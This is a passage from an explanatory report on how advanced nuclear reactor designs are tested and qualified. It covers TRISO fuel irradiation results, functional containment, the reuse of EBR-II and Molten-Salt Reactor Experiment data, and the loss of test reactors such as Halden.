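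This position is stronger than the original claim because the safety of the tubes no longer depends on oscillations never happening. However, the method must correctly predict the onset of oscillations in a full-size generator, and nobody has yet run one.

### What the test plans left out

The AP600 tests were most informative about problems that had been identified beforehand. Taylor's staff named particular interactions in 1992, and engineers then built facilities in which those interactions could occur and placed instruments to detect them. Tests that simulated whole accidents also revealed some effects that nobody had predicted, such as the water hammer in ROSA. But a facility can reveal unexpected effects only in the parts of the plant that it reproduces.

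In a long accident, the AP1000 depends on steam condensing on the inside of the containment shell and running down into gutters, which return the water to the refuelling tank. The APEX test facility had no such shell. Its operators released the steam to the atmosphere, measured it and added the same amount of water back to the tanks. This was a sensible simplification for studying the reactor's cooling system, but it built in the assumption that all the water would return. In the 2010s, after the design had been certified, Westinghouse found that more water would drip off the shell or collect elsewhere than it had assumed, and added gutters and downspouts to catch more of it.

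NuScale had a similar problem with boron, which is dissolved in the reactor's water to help control the chain reaction. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the condensed steam contains very little. If a large volume of this diluted water flowed into the core, it could restart the chain reaction. In 2020, late in the review of the first design, NuScale added holes to the riser, the chimney above the core, to keep the boron better mixed. Tests in an electrically heated loop could not have revealed a restart, because the heaters produce the same power however much boron the water contains.

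Analysis and review revealed both problems while the designers could still fix them with fairly simple changes. Reviewers can look for others by listing everything that a test facility's operators supply or control, such as returned water, heater power and starting conditions, and asking what evidence shows that the plant will supply or control each of them on its own.

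## Qualifying a new fuel: coated particles as the main barrier

Engineers can test a cooling system with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel, but they need real fuel to test whether it retains its radioactive material. These fuel tests matter most for high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, whose designers rely on the coatings of TRISO particles for much of the containment that a containment building would provide. To test the coatings, engineers irradiate real particles for a year or more, then heat them in furnaces and count how many fail.

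### What it means to qualify a fuel

NRC regulations do not define fuel qualification, so the agency's staff wrote a framework for it in 2022, *Fuel Qualification for Advanced Reactors*. A fuel is qualified when there is reasonable assurance that fuel made to its specification will perform as the safety analysis describes. The framework mainly covers solid fuels, and the NRC has supported work on a separate method for fuel dissolved in molten salt.

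The manufacturing specification sets the fuel's dimensions, its ingredients and permitted impurities, and the final state of its materials, such as their grain structure. The applicant must control the properties that affect safety, but does not have to fix every factory setting.

The applicant also defines a performance envelope, which is the range of conditions the fuel must withstand in normal operation and accidents. For TRISO fuel, the main conditions are temperature, power, burnup and neutron dose. Burnup is the percentage of the original uranium atoms that have split. The neutron dose matters because fast neutrons knock atoms out of place, which makes materials shrink, swell or crack. The applicant must then show that few enough particles fail within the envelope, and estimate how much radioactive material would escape in an accident. The result applies only to fuel that meets the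 specification and stays inside the envelope.

Irradiation tests are slow, so developers have looked for faster methods, such as testing very small samples that reach a given burnup sooner. The NRC's staff accept these methods as a way to learn how a fuel behaves. But they want further justification before an applicant uses the data in place of tests on full-size fuel, because nobody has shown how the differences in size and conditions affect the results. Slow processes such as diffusion also have less time to damage the fuel in a faster test.

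The NRC considers fuel a safety feature under 50.43(e), so an applicant needs these data before it can get an operating licence. The framework also supports applications under the NRC's new Part 53.

### Inside a TRISO particle

A TRISO particle has a central kernel of uranium fuel a little under half a millimetre wide. A buffer of porous carbon about 0.1 millimetres thick surrounds the kernel, giving gases room to collect and absorbing some of the kernel's swelling. Three thinner layers surround the buffer: dense carbon, silicon carbide and more dense carbon. The silicon carbide is the main barrier to metallic fission products such as caesium. The dense carbon layers shrink under irradiation and squeeze the silicon carbide, which helps it resist the gas pressure inside.

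A particle can fail in several ways:

- **Gas pressure.** Fission produces gases and also frees oxygen from uranium oxide, which combines with the buffer's carbon to form carbon monoxide. If the pressure gets too high, the coatings burst.
- **Kernel migration.** When one side of the particle is hotter, carbon monoxide can carry carbon to the cooler side. The kernel then creeps towards the hot side and into the coatings.
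- **Cracking.** The inner carbon layer can crack as it shrinks, or tear when the buffer pulls away from it. The crack puts stress on the silicon carbide and exposes it to chemical attack.
- **Chemical attack.** Palladium, a fission product, can eat into the silicon carbide, as can metals from outside the particle, such as nickel.
- **Manufacturing defects.** A layer may be missing, too thin or cracked from the start.

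US developers reduce the first two problems by using uranium oxycarbide, a mixture of uranium oxide and uranium carbide. The carbide takes up the freed oxygen, so less carbon monoxide forms.

At high enough temperatures, silver passes through the silicon carbide of even an intact particle, as do smaller amounts of europium and strontium. If only the silicon carbide fails, caesium can escape, but the carbon layers still hold in the fission gases. If all the layers fail, the gases escape too.

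### AGR-1 and AGR-2

DOE's Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR) programme tested oxycarbide particles in the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho, one of the few reactors suitable for such work. Technicians pressed the particles into compacts, small graphite-based cylinders that each hold a few thousand particles, and sealed the compacts in steel capsules. A mixture of helium and neon flowed through each capsule. Neon conducts heat less well than helium, so changing the mixture adjusted the temperature. The gas also carried any escaping krypton and xenon to detectors, which could reveal individual particle failures.

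AGR-1 ran from December 2006 to November 2009, accumulating the equivalent of 620 days at full power. It contained about 300,000 particles, which reached burnups of 11.3–19.6%, several times the usual level in a light-water reactor. The average temperature of the compacts was between 955 and 1,136°C, and no particle failed completely.

AGR-2 ran from 2010 to 2013 and included 114,000 oxycarbide particles, some made with larger-scale equipment. They reached lower burnups, 7.3–13.2%, but the hottest fuel averaged up to 1,360°C. The test showed no definite sign of a particle failure. However, traces of uranium outside the particles also released gas, as failed particles would, so the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* of the results, issued in 2020, allowed for up to four particle failures.

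Technicians then took compacts apart to look for particles that had lost caesium, and heated other compacts in furnaces at 1,600–1,800°C for hundreds of hours. Designers of modern gas-cooled reactors generally aim to keep the fuel below about 1,600°C even if all the helium escapes. The furnace tests therefore covered the expected accident temperatures and some margin above them.

| Condition | Silicon carbide failures, 95% upper bound |
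|---|---|
| During irradiation | 1 in 28,000 |
| In the furnace at 1,600°C | 1 in 5,900 |
| In the furnace at 1,800°C | 1 in 770 |

The failure rate rose with temperature but did not jump at 1,600°C. This is an advantage over metal-clad fuel, which suffers significant damage at sustained temperatures above about 1,200°C. The silicon carbide failed mainly because the shrinking buffer had cracked the inner carbon layer, a process that differed from the failures in earlier TRISO tests and in the existing computer models. The NRC therefore accepted the failure rates as measurements for a large population of particles, but said the data could not be used to predict when a particular particle would fail.

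### How many intact particles are enough

The 3/n rule for clean accident records also applies to particles. If n particles all survive a test, the 95% upper bound on their failure rate is about 3/n, so 300,000 intact particles support a failure rate of no more than one in 100,000 under the same conditions. A new reactor type cannot accumulate 300,000 reactor-years, but AGR-1 irradiated 300,000 particles in a single experiment.

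Each failure makes the required sample larger:

| Failures seen | Upper bound on failure rate | Particles needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 915,000 |

For AGR-2, four failures in 114,000 particles give an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 12,000. This is much weaker than the AGR-1 result, mostly because the sample was smaller and the NRC assumed the worst about the gas readings. With no failures, the same sample would have given a bound of one in 38,000.

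A reactor can tolerate some particle failures because each particle contains so little radioactive material. In a core with 4 billion particles, a failure rate of one in 100,000 means 40,000 failed particles, but together they hold only a hundred-thousandth of the core's total. The designer can include their releases when calculating the public's radiation dose.

The arithmetic depends on the particles failing independently. Particles from one production batch may share a defect, and particles in one part of a reactor share the same temperature and chemistry. A single cause can therefore damage thousands at once, as happened in the programme's final irradiation.

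### The failures in AGR-5/6/7

AGR-5/6/7 was supposed to provide the main data for qualifying the fuel. The company BWXT made all the kernels, coatings and compacts on production-scale equipment. The experiment ran from February 2018 to July 2020, with more than half a million particles in five capsules. One capsule was deliberately overheated to 1,350–1,500°C. Capsule 1 contained over half the particles, including most of those meant to run at 900–1,250°C.

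In autumn 2019, the gas from Capsule 1 became so radioactive that it overwhelmed the detectors. More than 1,000 particles may have failed by early October, which would be more than one in 300 if the capsule held about 300,000 particles, as its packing density implies. The final number is unknown because the capsule's gas line had also broken down.

Stempien, Palmer and Pham (2022), in *Initial Observations from Advanced Gas Reactor (AGR)-5/6/7 Capsule 1*, traced the probable cause to the temperature sensors. Some had nickel sheaths inside niobium sleeves. The engineers knew that nickel attacks silicon carbide, because it had damaged a few particles in AGR-2, so they allowed sleeved nickel only where the temperature would stay below 1,050°C. They calculated that these sensors would get no hotter than 1,028°C.

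The capsule ran hotter than that. A graphite block held the fuel, and a gas-filled gap of 0.2 millimetres separated it from the water-cooled steel shell. Small bumps on the block were meant to keep it centred, but a drawing error made them too short, so the block could shift sideways by up to 0.13 millimetres. Less heat escaped where the gap widened. In later modelling, shifts of 0.05–0.1 millimetres would have raised fuel temperatures by 100–200°C.

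The sensors did not reveal the problem because they measured temperature only at their tips, some of which were in the cooler lower part of the capsule. They read below 1,000°C, while the hottest parts of the same sensors may have been above 1,200°C. Nickel and niobium in contact can melt at 1,184°C. The operators also raised the temperature during the summer because they thought some fuel was too cool for the test.

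There is good evidence for this explanation. When technicians opened the capsule, they found three columns of deposits alongside the three longest nickel-sheathed sensors. The deposits contained a radioactive form of cobalt that is produced when neutrons strike nickel, and some of the nearest compacts had dark patches and shiny specks. In April 2022, Stempien and colleagues still described nickel attack as a hypothesis and planned to examine the particles more closely.

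If they are right, the experiment was at fault, not the fuel. But the programme lost much of its best evidence about production-scale fuel at ordinary operating temperatures. The failures also showed that designers need to keep nickel alloys away from hot fuel.

The other capsules continued to provide data. *Destructive PIE and Safety Testing of Six AGR-5/6/7 Capsule 2 Compacts* describes furnace tests of four compacts for about 300 hours, three at 1,600°C and one at 1,800°C. In an earlier set of 1,600°C tests on AGR-5/6/7 fuel, the compacts irradiated below 920°C showed no sign of silicon carbide failure. A compact irradiated at 1,361°C appeared to have one failed particle after more than 200 hours.

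### What the NRC approved in 2020

The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, submitted the AGR-1 and AGR-2 results to the NRC in 2019 so that any company developing a TRISO-fuelled reactor could cite them. NRC staff accepted that the tests showed good performance over a range of conditions. They also agreed that particles with properties in the tested ranges would perform satisfactorily and that applicants could use the measured failure rates and releases.

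The approval depends on the finished particle's properties, regardless of who made it or how. This saves each manufacturer from repeating the whole programme, but the list has to include every important property. The institute's first version left out the grain structure of the silicon carbide, the carbon content of the kernel and the ratio of kernel to buffer. It added material on all three after questions from the staff. The revised version still has no numerical limit on grain size, only a picture showing roughly the largest acceptable grains.

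The NRC also set several limits:

- The approval covers only the particle. Each applicant has to qualify the finished compact or pebble, including any uranium contamination in it.
- An applicant whose kernels differ in size, carbon content or burnup has to show that the data still apply.
- Above about 1,600°C, an applicant has to justify using the furnace results for its own accidents or supply more tests or analysis. Rapid power increases also need separate justification.
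- The tests did not measure short-lived fission products other than gases, because these had decayed before anyone examined the fuel. Iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid, has a half-life of eight days.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in its letter to the NRC, called the data "a valuable starting point" and supported the conditions. There is less data for some parts of the envelope. Only AGR-1 took fuel much beyond 15% burnup, so an applicant planning to exceed that level would depend mainly on particles from that experiment.

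Other companies have used the approval for quite different fuel. Ultra Safe Nuclear Corporation's design puts the particles in ceramic pellets, which need separate evidence. According to the NRC's review of the company's qualification plan, the plan relies on the AGR data for the particles.

A short run in a small reactor cannot replace a long irradiation. Radiant planned to operate its Kaleidos test reactor in Idaho for at least 150 hours at full power, according to World Nuclear News' *TRISO fuel delivered for Kaleidos reactor experiment* (2026). This would test how the fuel works in a complete reactor, but the AGR-1 irradiation lasted about a hundred times as long.

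### Functional containment

In a light-water reactor, a pipe break can release a large amount of steam and damage the fuel cladding, so the containment building has to withstand pressure and leak very little. NRC staff proposed a more flexible approach in *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018), based on a "functional containment", which is a barrier or set of barriers that limits the release of radioactive material. The designer sorts possible events by frequency, applies stricter release limits to the more frequent ones, and works out how much each barrier must hold back in each event. If the coated particles and other barriers hold back enough, the building does not have to be leak-tight.

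The commissioners approved this approach in December 2018. *Key Commission Policy Issue Regarding Containment Now Resolved* (2018), published by GAIN, a DOE programme that supports reactor developers, said the question had been open for more than 25 years. Fort St. Vrain in Colorado, the last commercial US reactor without a light-water type of containment, received its licence in 1973.

Supporters argue that billions of separate coatings are a better barrier than one building because no single break can open them all. Unlike steam, helium does not condense, so a sealed building would stay under pressure after a leak. That pressure could push out radioactive material released later, as the fuel heated up. A vented building lets the helium out early, when it carries little radioactivity.

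But with a vented building, safety depends much more on the quality of the particles. A containment building still works if a factory produces a bad batch of fuel, but a functional containment may lose its main barrier. Manufacturers can examine only a sample of the billions of particles they make. They can crush or dissolve sample compacts to find exposed uranium, which catches many defects, and use the 3/n rule to work out how large the sample must be. Once the reactor is running, operators can monitor the helium for krypton and xenon. This would reveal particles that had failed completely, but could miss those in which only the silicon carbide had failed. Failures of the silicon carbide alone were more common in the AGR tests than complete failures.

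Air and water entering the core are harder to deal with. The AGR-1 and AGR-2 furnace tests took place in helium, but a broken pipe could let in air, and a leaking steam generator could let in water. Hot graphite reacts with both. Air can burn away the graphite around the particles, and steam can react with the kernels of particles that have already failed and release more radioactive material. Designers reply that little air can reach the core, that graphite reacts slowly at the expected temperatures, and that silicon carbide forms a protective oxide skin in air. They can also fit valves to isolate a leaking steam generator. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on the particular plant, and the AGR-1 and AGR-2 failure rates don't show whether they hold.

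The case for functional containment is therefore strongest for accidents in which the fuel gets hot but stays in helium. For accidents involving air or water, an applicant needs further tests or must rely on other barriers, which may include the building.

### What X-energy still has to show

The NRC (2026) described X-energy's Xe-100 construction permit as its third for an advanced reactor that year. For that permit, X-energy needed only a plan for qualifying its fuel.

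X-energy can use the AGR results for much of its case, but its reactor uses graphite balls called pebbles, about the size of billiard balls, instead of the small cylinders in the AGR tests. Before the plant can operate, the company has to show that its particles match the tested ones and that making them into pebbles does not damage them. It also has to show how much radioactive material the pebbles release, including short-lived iodine, and that the fuel stays within justified limits in possible Xe-100 accidents.

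Factory measurements can show whether the particles fall within the approved ranges. An irradiation test of pebbles from X-energy's own production line would provide a further check, because it could reveal the effect of a property that nobody had thought to specify.

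## Using experimental data from the 1960s to the 1980s

X-energy can still irradiate its fuel in an American test reactor, but designers of sodium-cooled fast reactors cannot, because the United States shut down its last fast test reactors in the 1990s. Designers of sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors rely heavily on measurements from three old government reactors. Experimental Breeder Reactor-II (EBR-II), a small sodium-cooled reactor in Idaho, ran from 1964 to 1994. The Fast Flux Test Facility (FFTF), a larger sodium-cooled reactor in Washington state, ran from 1982 to 1992. The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, ran from 1965 to 1969 and was the country's only long run of a molten-salt reactor.

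An applicant can use such legacy data as test evidence under 50.43(e) but must show that the measurements are sound. Appendix B to the NRC's Part 50 requires a quality-assurance programme for safety-related work, which lets a reviewer trace each result to a calibrated instrument and trained staff. The Atomic Energy Commission adopted Appendix B in 1970, after the Oak Ridge reactor had shut down. Older laboratories often discarded calibration records, lost drawings or reported temperatures without uncertainties. If a sensor read 20°C too low, a reviewer cannot tell from the recorded temperature alone, and a code fitted to that temperature will repeat the error.

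Even surviving records can be hard to interpret. *Qualification of Metallic Fuel Data for Advanced SFR Applications* (2022) describes fuel-pin diameter measurements from EBR-II that survive as traces, with few details of the scales, scan direction or uncertainty. To find where the fuel begins, an analyst looks for the blip where the instrument's rollers hit the pin's lower end plug, then adds the distance from there to the fuel, which must come from a drawing or a neutron image of the pin.

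### Four ways to qualify old data

The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Regarding the Argonne National Laboratory Quality Assurance Program Plan* (2020) lists four methods from an engineering standard called NQA-1.

- Reviewers can show that the original laboratory had an equivalent quality programme. They need its calibration and training records.
- They can look for corroborating data from other sources. Agreement means most when the other laboratory used different instruments, since two laboratories can make the same mistake.
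- Confirmatory testing repeats some of the work, for example by measuring stored fuel again. This is the most direct check, but it requires surviving samples or a facility that can recreate the conditions.
- In a peer review, experts judge whether the original method was acceptable, how large the uncertainties are and whether the conclusions follow. They can work with incomplete records, but the result depends on their judgement.

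Argonne National Laboratory, which operated EBR-II, worked through these options for its database of metallic fuel. It first checked whether one of the simplest measurements, the density of fuel from a pin called T314, had been made under an equivalent quality programme. Reviewers had the laboratory's quality plan, the measurement procedures, the data books and diagrams of where technicians had cut the pin. They found reasonable evidence that the laboratory had intended to work to such a standard, but no calibration or training records to prove that it had. Argonne concluded that more complicated measurements would fail the same check. It could not use corroboration either, because no other programme had produced comparable data.

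Argonne also dropped confirmatory testing. The 2022 paper attributes the decision to the NRC's review, while the NRC wrote that Argonne "chose to delete" the method. Argonne made the change in October 2019, less than a month after the NRC sent it questions, so both accounts may be partly right.

The remaining option was peer review. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Quality Assurance Program Plan for SFR Metallic Fuel Data Qualification* (2020), the reviewers include experts who helped to produce the data. They may remember details that nobody wrote down, but they also have a reason to judge their own work favourably. Adding reviewers from outside the original programme would reduce this problem.

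The NRC accepted the plan in April 2020, and its auditors concluded in 2021 that Argonne was applying adequate controls. This approval covers the process for checking data, so an applicant still has to show that the measurements it uses are accurate enough for their purpose and relevant to its reactor. Argonne first qualified data for Oklo's small fast reactor, covering one fuel alloy and one type of steel cladding at low burnup. It has since been qualifying data for TerraPower's Natrium.

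### What the metallic fuel record covers

Natrium's first fuel is an alloy of uranium with 10% zirconium, in pins clad with HT9 steel. In its fuel qualification report, TerraPower (2023) counts about 130,000 metallic pins in the historical record. That total is misleading because the pin design changed. Metallic fuel swells as fission gas collects inside it. Early pins left little room for this, so the fuel soon pressed against the cladding. In later pins, the fuel filled only 75% of the space inside the cladding, so it could swell until its gas bubbles joined up and released their gas into an empty section at the top of the pin.

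| Number of pins | Space filled by fuel | Burnup |
|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 85% or more | 2.6% |
| 30,000 | 75% | 8% |
| 13,000, with a larger diameter | 75% | 10% |
| 1,050, developed for FFTF | 75% | Varied, up to about 15% |

Two-thirds of the pins are of the older type, which Natrium will not use. The 1,050 FFTF pins are the most relevant because they had HT9 cladding and a fuel column 91 centimetres long, compared with 34 centimetres in EBR-II. They released about as much gas as the shorter pins. But the chemical reaction between fuel and cladding was not always deepest at the top of the fuel column, so engineers cannot assume that a long pin will behave like a scaled-up short one.

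The record is also good evidence of reliability. TerraPower reports 22 leaks among 13,600 alloy pins in EBR-II, 19 of them in high-temperature tests that deliberately ran pins to failure. If the other three occurred in ordinary service, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 7.75/13,600, or one in 1,750 pins. In seven further tests, operators kept leaking pins in the reactor for 34 to 233 days, and the pins differed little from intact ones, which suggests that a leak would not quickly get worse.

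Checking a computer code requires much more detailed data than counting leaks does. Argonne's database covers about 1,900 EBR-II fuel pins, with diameter measurements for roughly 1,000 and neutron images for about 900. The database's operating temperatures and burnups were calculated with old codes, so Argonne has to qualify those codes too.

TerraPower intends to keep its fuel within the burnup and operating limits of the historical pins, and to examine some of it at intermediate burnups once the reactor is running. This is a sensible use of old data because it limits how far the company has to extrapolate. However, TerraPower withholds the dimensions of Natrium's pins from the public version of its report, so outsiders cannot check how closely the pins match the historical ones.

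### The April 1986 tests at EBR-II

On 3 April 1986, EBR-II's operators ran two tests from full power to see whether the reactor would shut itself down without a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods. That morning, they disabled the automatic scram for a loss of flow and switched off the pumps that pushed sodium through the core. Later that day, they left those pumps running but stopped the separate sodium loop that carried heat away from the reactor. Its flow ceased within about three minutes.

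After the pumps stopped, the sodium in the hottest parts of the core reached roughly 700°C, compared with a normal core outlet temperature of about 470°C. The peak came within about 90 seconds, and temperatures then fell as the fission power dropped towards zero. The loss of heat removal was gentler. It warmed the sodium entering the core by some tens of degrees, which was enough to shut down the chain reaction. Neither test damaged the plant, and Planchon, Golden and colleagues reported in *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* that natural processes, mainly thermal expansion, shut the reactor down both times.

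As the core heats up, its materials expand, more neutrons escape, and the chain reaction slows. A simple balance shows where the temperatures settle. Let P be the power and F the coolant flow, each as a fraction of its normal value, and let ΔT be the change in the temperature of the sodium entering the core. The effects on the chain reaction must cancel:

A(P − 1) + B(P/F − 1) + C × ΔT = 0.

A represents the effect of the fuel being hotter than the sodium, B the effect of the sodium heating up as it crosses the core, and C the effect of warmer sodium coming in. All three are negative, so higher temperatures slow the chain reaction.

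When the pumps stop, the large pool of sodium keeps the incoming temperature almost constant, so ΔT is about zero. Once P is also close to zero, the equation gives P/F = 1 + A/B, where P/F is the sodium's temperature rise across the core relative to normal. Metallic fuel conducts heat well, so it runs only a little hotter than the sodium, and A is small. If A is a third of B, the temperature rise settles at 1.33 times normal. Oxide fuel runs much hotter inside and speeds up the chain reaction more as it cools, so A is larger. If A is twice B, the rise settles at three times normal.

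When heat removal stops but the pumps keep running, both P and P/F approach zero, and ΔT = (A + B)/C. A small A reduces ΔT here too. The equation does not give the early temperature peak, which depends on how quickly the pumps slow down compared with how quickly the power falls.

EBR-II's engineers worked up to these tests gradually. In May 1985 they stopped the flow at reduced power, and *Loss-of-flow-without-scram tests in Experimental Breeder Reactor-II* reported good agreement between the measurements and predictions made beforehand. This makes the 1986 result more convincing than a single successful demonstration.

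The EBR-II tests were strong evidence about two particular accidents in a small reactor whose other equipment was working. Some accounts overstate this evidence. Idaho National Laboratory's *Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* says the tests simulated the failures that caused the meltdowns at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. But the Chernobyl accident was a power surge, and at Three Mile Island the control rods had already shut the reactor down when loss of water uncovered the core.

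### Reproducing the tests with modern codes

From 2012 to 2016, the IAEA organised a comparison of codes against two EBR-II tests: the April 1986 loss of flow, known as SHRT-45R, and SHRT-17, the most severe loss of flow with a scram. Experts from 19 organisations in 11 countries took part, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA concludes research project on fast reactor safety*. They made blind predictions, then revised their models after seeing the measurements.

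The codes generally reproduced the course of the tests, but SHRT-45R was harder to reproduce because it had no scram. In a test with a scram, the analyst knows that the control rods have stopped the chain reaction. Without one, the code has to calculate the power from several competing temperature effects, and an error in the power changes the temperatures that produce those effects. *Conclusions of a Benchmark Study on the EBR-II SHRT-45R Experiment* (Zhang and Bates, 2017) found that the pumps' behaviour, natural convection and the mechanical behaviour of the core all had a large effect. A code therefore has to predict small movements of the core's structure as well as the flow of sodium.

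Bates worked for TerraPower, which needs such codes because it cannot apply EBR-II's results directly to Natrium. Natrium will produce 840 megawatts of heat, more than 13 times as much as EBR-II. When sodium gets hotter and thinner, it lets more neutrons escape, but this effect is weaker in a large core because a smaller share of neutrons can reach the edge. Thinner sodium also slows neutrons less, which tends to speed up the chain reaction. The values of A, B and C will therefore differ, so TerraPower has to calculate them for its own core and use the old tests to check its methods.

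Natrium will also have a conventional scram system, so its safety case does not depend on thermal expansion alone. In its *Memorandum and Order* (2026) authorising the construction permit, the NRC noted that sodium-cooled designs had been demonstrated before, but stressed that the permit did not approve Natrium's design.

Old data offer little help with one of the largest uncertainties about TerraPower's Natrium plant. The plant will transfer heat from sodium to molten salt, and the two could react if the heat exchanger leaks. EBR-II used its heat to make steam and FFTF released its heat to the air, so TerraPower needs new research on the heat exchangers. The permit requires annual progress reports to the NRC.

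### The Molten-Salt Reactor Experiment

The Oak Ridge reactor produced about 8 megawatts of heat from uranium dissolved in a mixture of lithium, beryllium and zirconium fluorides. The salt flowed through channels in a graphite core at around 650°C. Over four years it ran for the equivalent of more than 13,000 hours at full power. The pumps and heat exchanger worked, the salt remained stable and general corrosion was low. In 1968 the operators replaced the uranium-235 fuel with uranium-233, another isotope that can sustain a chain reaction.

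Engineers did not recognize a serious materials problem until they examined parts after the final shutdown and found shallow cracks wherever the nickel alloy had touched the fuel salt. Researchers traced the cracks to tellurium, a fission product that weakens the boundaries between the metal's grains. In later laboratory tests, they reduced the cracking by changing the alloy and by controlling the salt's chemistry so that less tellurium attacked the metal.

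The reactor's short life makes it hard to say how serious this would be in a power plant. Its 13,000 full-power hours are about a year and a half, while a commercial plant might run for 40 years, or 27 times as long. Over that time, a crack of 0.2 millimetres would grow to more than 5 millimetres if cracks deepen in proportion to time, but to only about 1 millimetre if they deepen with the square root of time, as in many processes that depend on diffusion. Designers need long tests of their own alloy and salt to find out which estimate is closer.

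Another problem took decades to emerge. The operators drained the fuel salt into tanks, where it solidified. Radiation slowly released fluorine from the cold salt, and some of the fluorine combined with uranium to form uranium hexafluoride gas. For years, staff periodically warmed the salt to make it reabsorb the fluorine, but in 1994 investigators found that uranium had moved through the pipes. About 2.6 kilograms had collected in a charcoal filter, where it created a risk of an accidental chain reaction. No test of the running reactor could have revealed this problem, because hot liquid salt does not accumulate fluorine in the same way.

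Modern calculations also do not reproduce the reactor's first criticality in 1965. The multiplication factor, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, is exactly 1 when the chain reaction is steady. *Molten Salt Reactor Experiment Benchmark Evaluation* calculated 1.02132, which is 2.154% above the experimental value. The estimated experimental uncertainty was 0.42%, and switching between three standard nuclear data libraries changes the result by 0.23%, so neither explains the gap. Similar gaps are common in models of graphite reactors.

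The code therefore underestimates how much uranium the reactor needed for a chain reaction. This error is in the safe direction during a first start-up, when operators add uranium gradually and would find the reactor less reactive than predicted. But until analysts know the cause, they cannot assume that the error will have the same size or direction in a different core.

More analysis of the old measurements may not settle such questions. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reported that the 1968 tests with uranium-233 could not improve the basic nuclear data, partly because the reactor's exact condition after its earlier run was uncertain. Gas bubbles in the moving salt also kept the laboratory from measuring delayed neutrons, the small share of neutrons that fission products emit seconds after fission. These neutrons make a reactor easier to control, but in a molten-salt reactor some of them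 appear outside the core, where they cannot sustain the chain reaction.

The Oak Ridge data are most useful for reactors with a similar fluoride salt, a graphite core and fuel dissolved in the salt. Even a similar reactor needs new calculations and materials tests if its core is larger, because a larger core loses fewer neutrons and produces more fission products. A design with TRISO fuel in fluoride salt can use some of the evidence on pumps and coolant chemistry, but its particle coatings should keep most of the tellurium away from the metal. Chloride-salt fast reactors have different chemistry and no graphite, so their designers will need mostly new data, some of which may come from small test reactors.

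## The shrinking supply of test facilities

Data on how fuel and metal behave under radiation have to come from a reactor, and fewer reactors can now provide them. Sweden, Denmark, France, Canada and Japan have all closed test reactors since 2000. Norway's Halden reactor, which had taken over much of their work, closed in 2018. In 2022, Congress stopped funding a planned American replacement for EBR-II and FFTF. An applicant with a new fuel may therefore wait years for a place in a suitable reactor.

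### What only a test reactor can do

Owners of light-water plants can test new fuel in their own reactors. They load a few experimental rods among the ordinary ones, run them for several years and then send them to a hot cell, a shielded room where technicians examine radioactive material with remote manipulators. The OECD NEA's *Tests and Research Reactor Capabilities for Nuclear Fuel and Material Studies* (2018) recommends this method for normal operating conditions, because a power plant reproduces those conditions best.

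But a plant owner cannot push fuel past its limits to see when it breaks, or load a fuel that the regulator has not accepted. Those tests need a research reactor. An irradiation reactor exposes samples to neutrons for months or years, often with sensors inside the fuel. A transient test reactor exposes them to a short, intense burst of power. The NEA paper gave priority to three kinds of test:

- **Power ramps.** Operators raise the power of used fuel quickly to find out when the expanding pellets crack the cladding. Laboratories can imitate part of this in a hot cell, but not well enough to replace the reactor test.
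- **Loss-of-coolant tests.** Engineers overheat a used rod to see whether the cladding bursts and the pellets crumble. A hot-cell furnace can do this, but it heats the rod from outside, whereas real fuel produces heat inside.
- **Reactivity tests.** These simulate a sudden surge in the chain reaction, such as when a control rod shoots out of the core. Only specialised pulse reactors can run them.

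In 2018, about 90% of the existing data from reactivity tests were more than 20 years old. Only nine data points covered the two cladding alloys then used in most French and American pressurised-water reactors.

Designers of sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors depend on test reactors even more, because no commercial plant in the United States can irradiate their fuel under the right conditions.

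### Why qualifying a fuel takes so long

Radiation damage depends on the neutron dose, which is the flux multiplied by time. If a cladding sample needs a dose of 10²³ fast neutrons per square centimetre, a plausible figure for a fast reactor, a flux of 4 × 10¹⁵ neutrons per square centimetre per second would deliver it in about 290 days of operation. A tenth of that flux would take about 2,900 days.

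The calendar time is longer because test reactors often stop for refuelling and repairs. Idaho's Advanced Test Reactor (ATR) ran for an average of 121 days a year between January 2015 and March 2025, according to *Action Needed to Approve Advanced Test Reactor Spent Fuel Plan* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. At that rate, the 2,900-day test would take 24 years. The AGR-1 fuel test, which took three years (2006–2009) to complete 620 full-power days, would take about five.

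The samples then have to cool until technicians can ship and handle them, and examining them can take years more. If the results lead to a change in the fuel, part of the cycle starts again. Wagner, the director of Idaho National Laboratory, told the Senate in *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner* (2026) that qualifying a new reactor material has historically taken 10 to 20 years.

### The closure of Halden

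Halden began as a prototype for supplying steam to industry, particularly paper mills. It became the world's main fuel-testing reactor partly because its heavy-water core had room for up to about 100 experiment positions. Usually 20 to 30 experiments ran at once. The water was at 240°C, much closer to a power plant's temperature than the water in most research reactors, so some tests did not need a separate hot-water loop.

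It specialised in measuring fuel while the reactor was running. Technicians cut a section from a used commercial rod, drilled a hole through the pellets, inserted a temperature sensor, refilled the rod with gas and welded it shut. When the rod was irradiated again, the sensor showed how burnup changed the fuel's temperature. Other instruments tracked the rod's diameter and the growth of cracks in steel. Regulators used this data to judge whether old plants could keep running, and fuel companies used it to support higher burnups.

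Halden acquired many of these methods from reactors that closed. The rod-rebuilding technique came from Denmark's Risø laboratory, whose reactor closed in 2000, and Halden took on power-ramp tests after Sweden's R2 reactor closed in 2005. This preserved the skills but concentrated them in one reactor that had started up in 1959, in a country with no nuclear power plants.

Organisations in 19 countries shared the cost of a joint programme at the Halden reactor, and individual companies paid for their own tests. World Nuclear News' *Halden Reactor to be decommissioned* reports that the owner, the Norwegian research foundation IFE, still lost more than €18 million on its nuclear operations in seven years and said it could not carry the financial risk. IFE closed the reactor permanently in June 2018. Three American fuel vendors had tests planned there, according to World Nuclear News' *Opportunities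 from Halden closure discussed* (2018).

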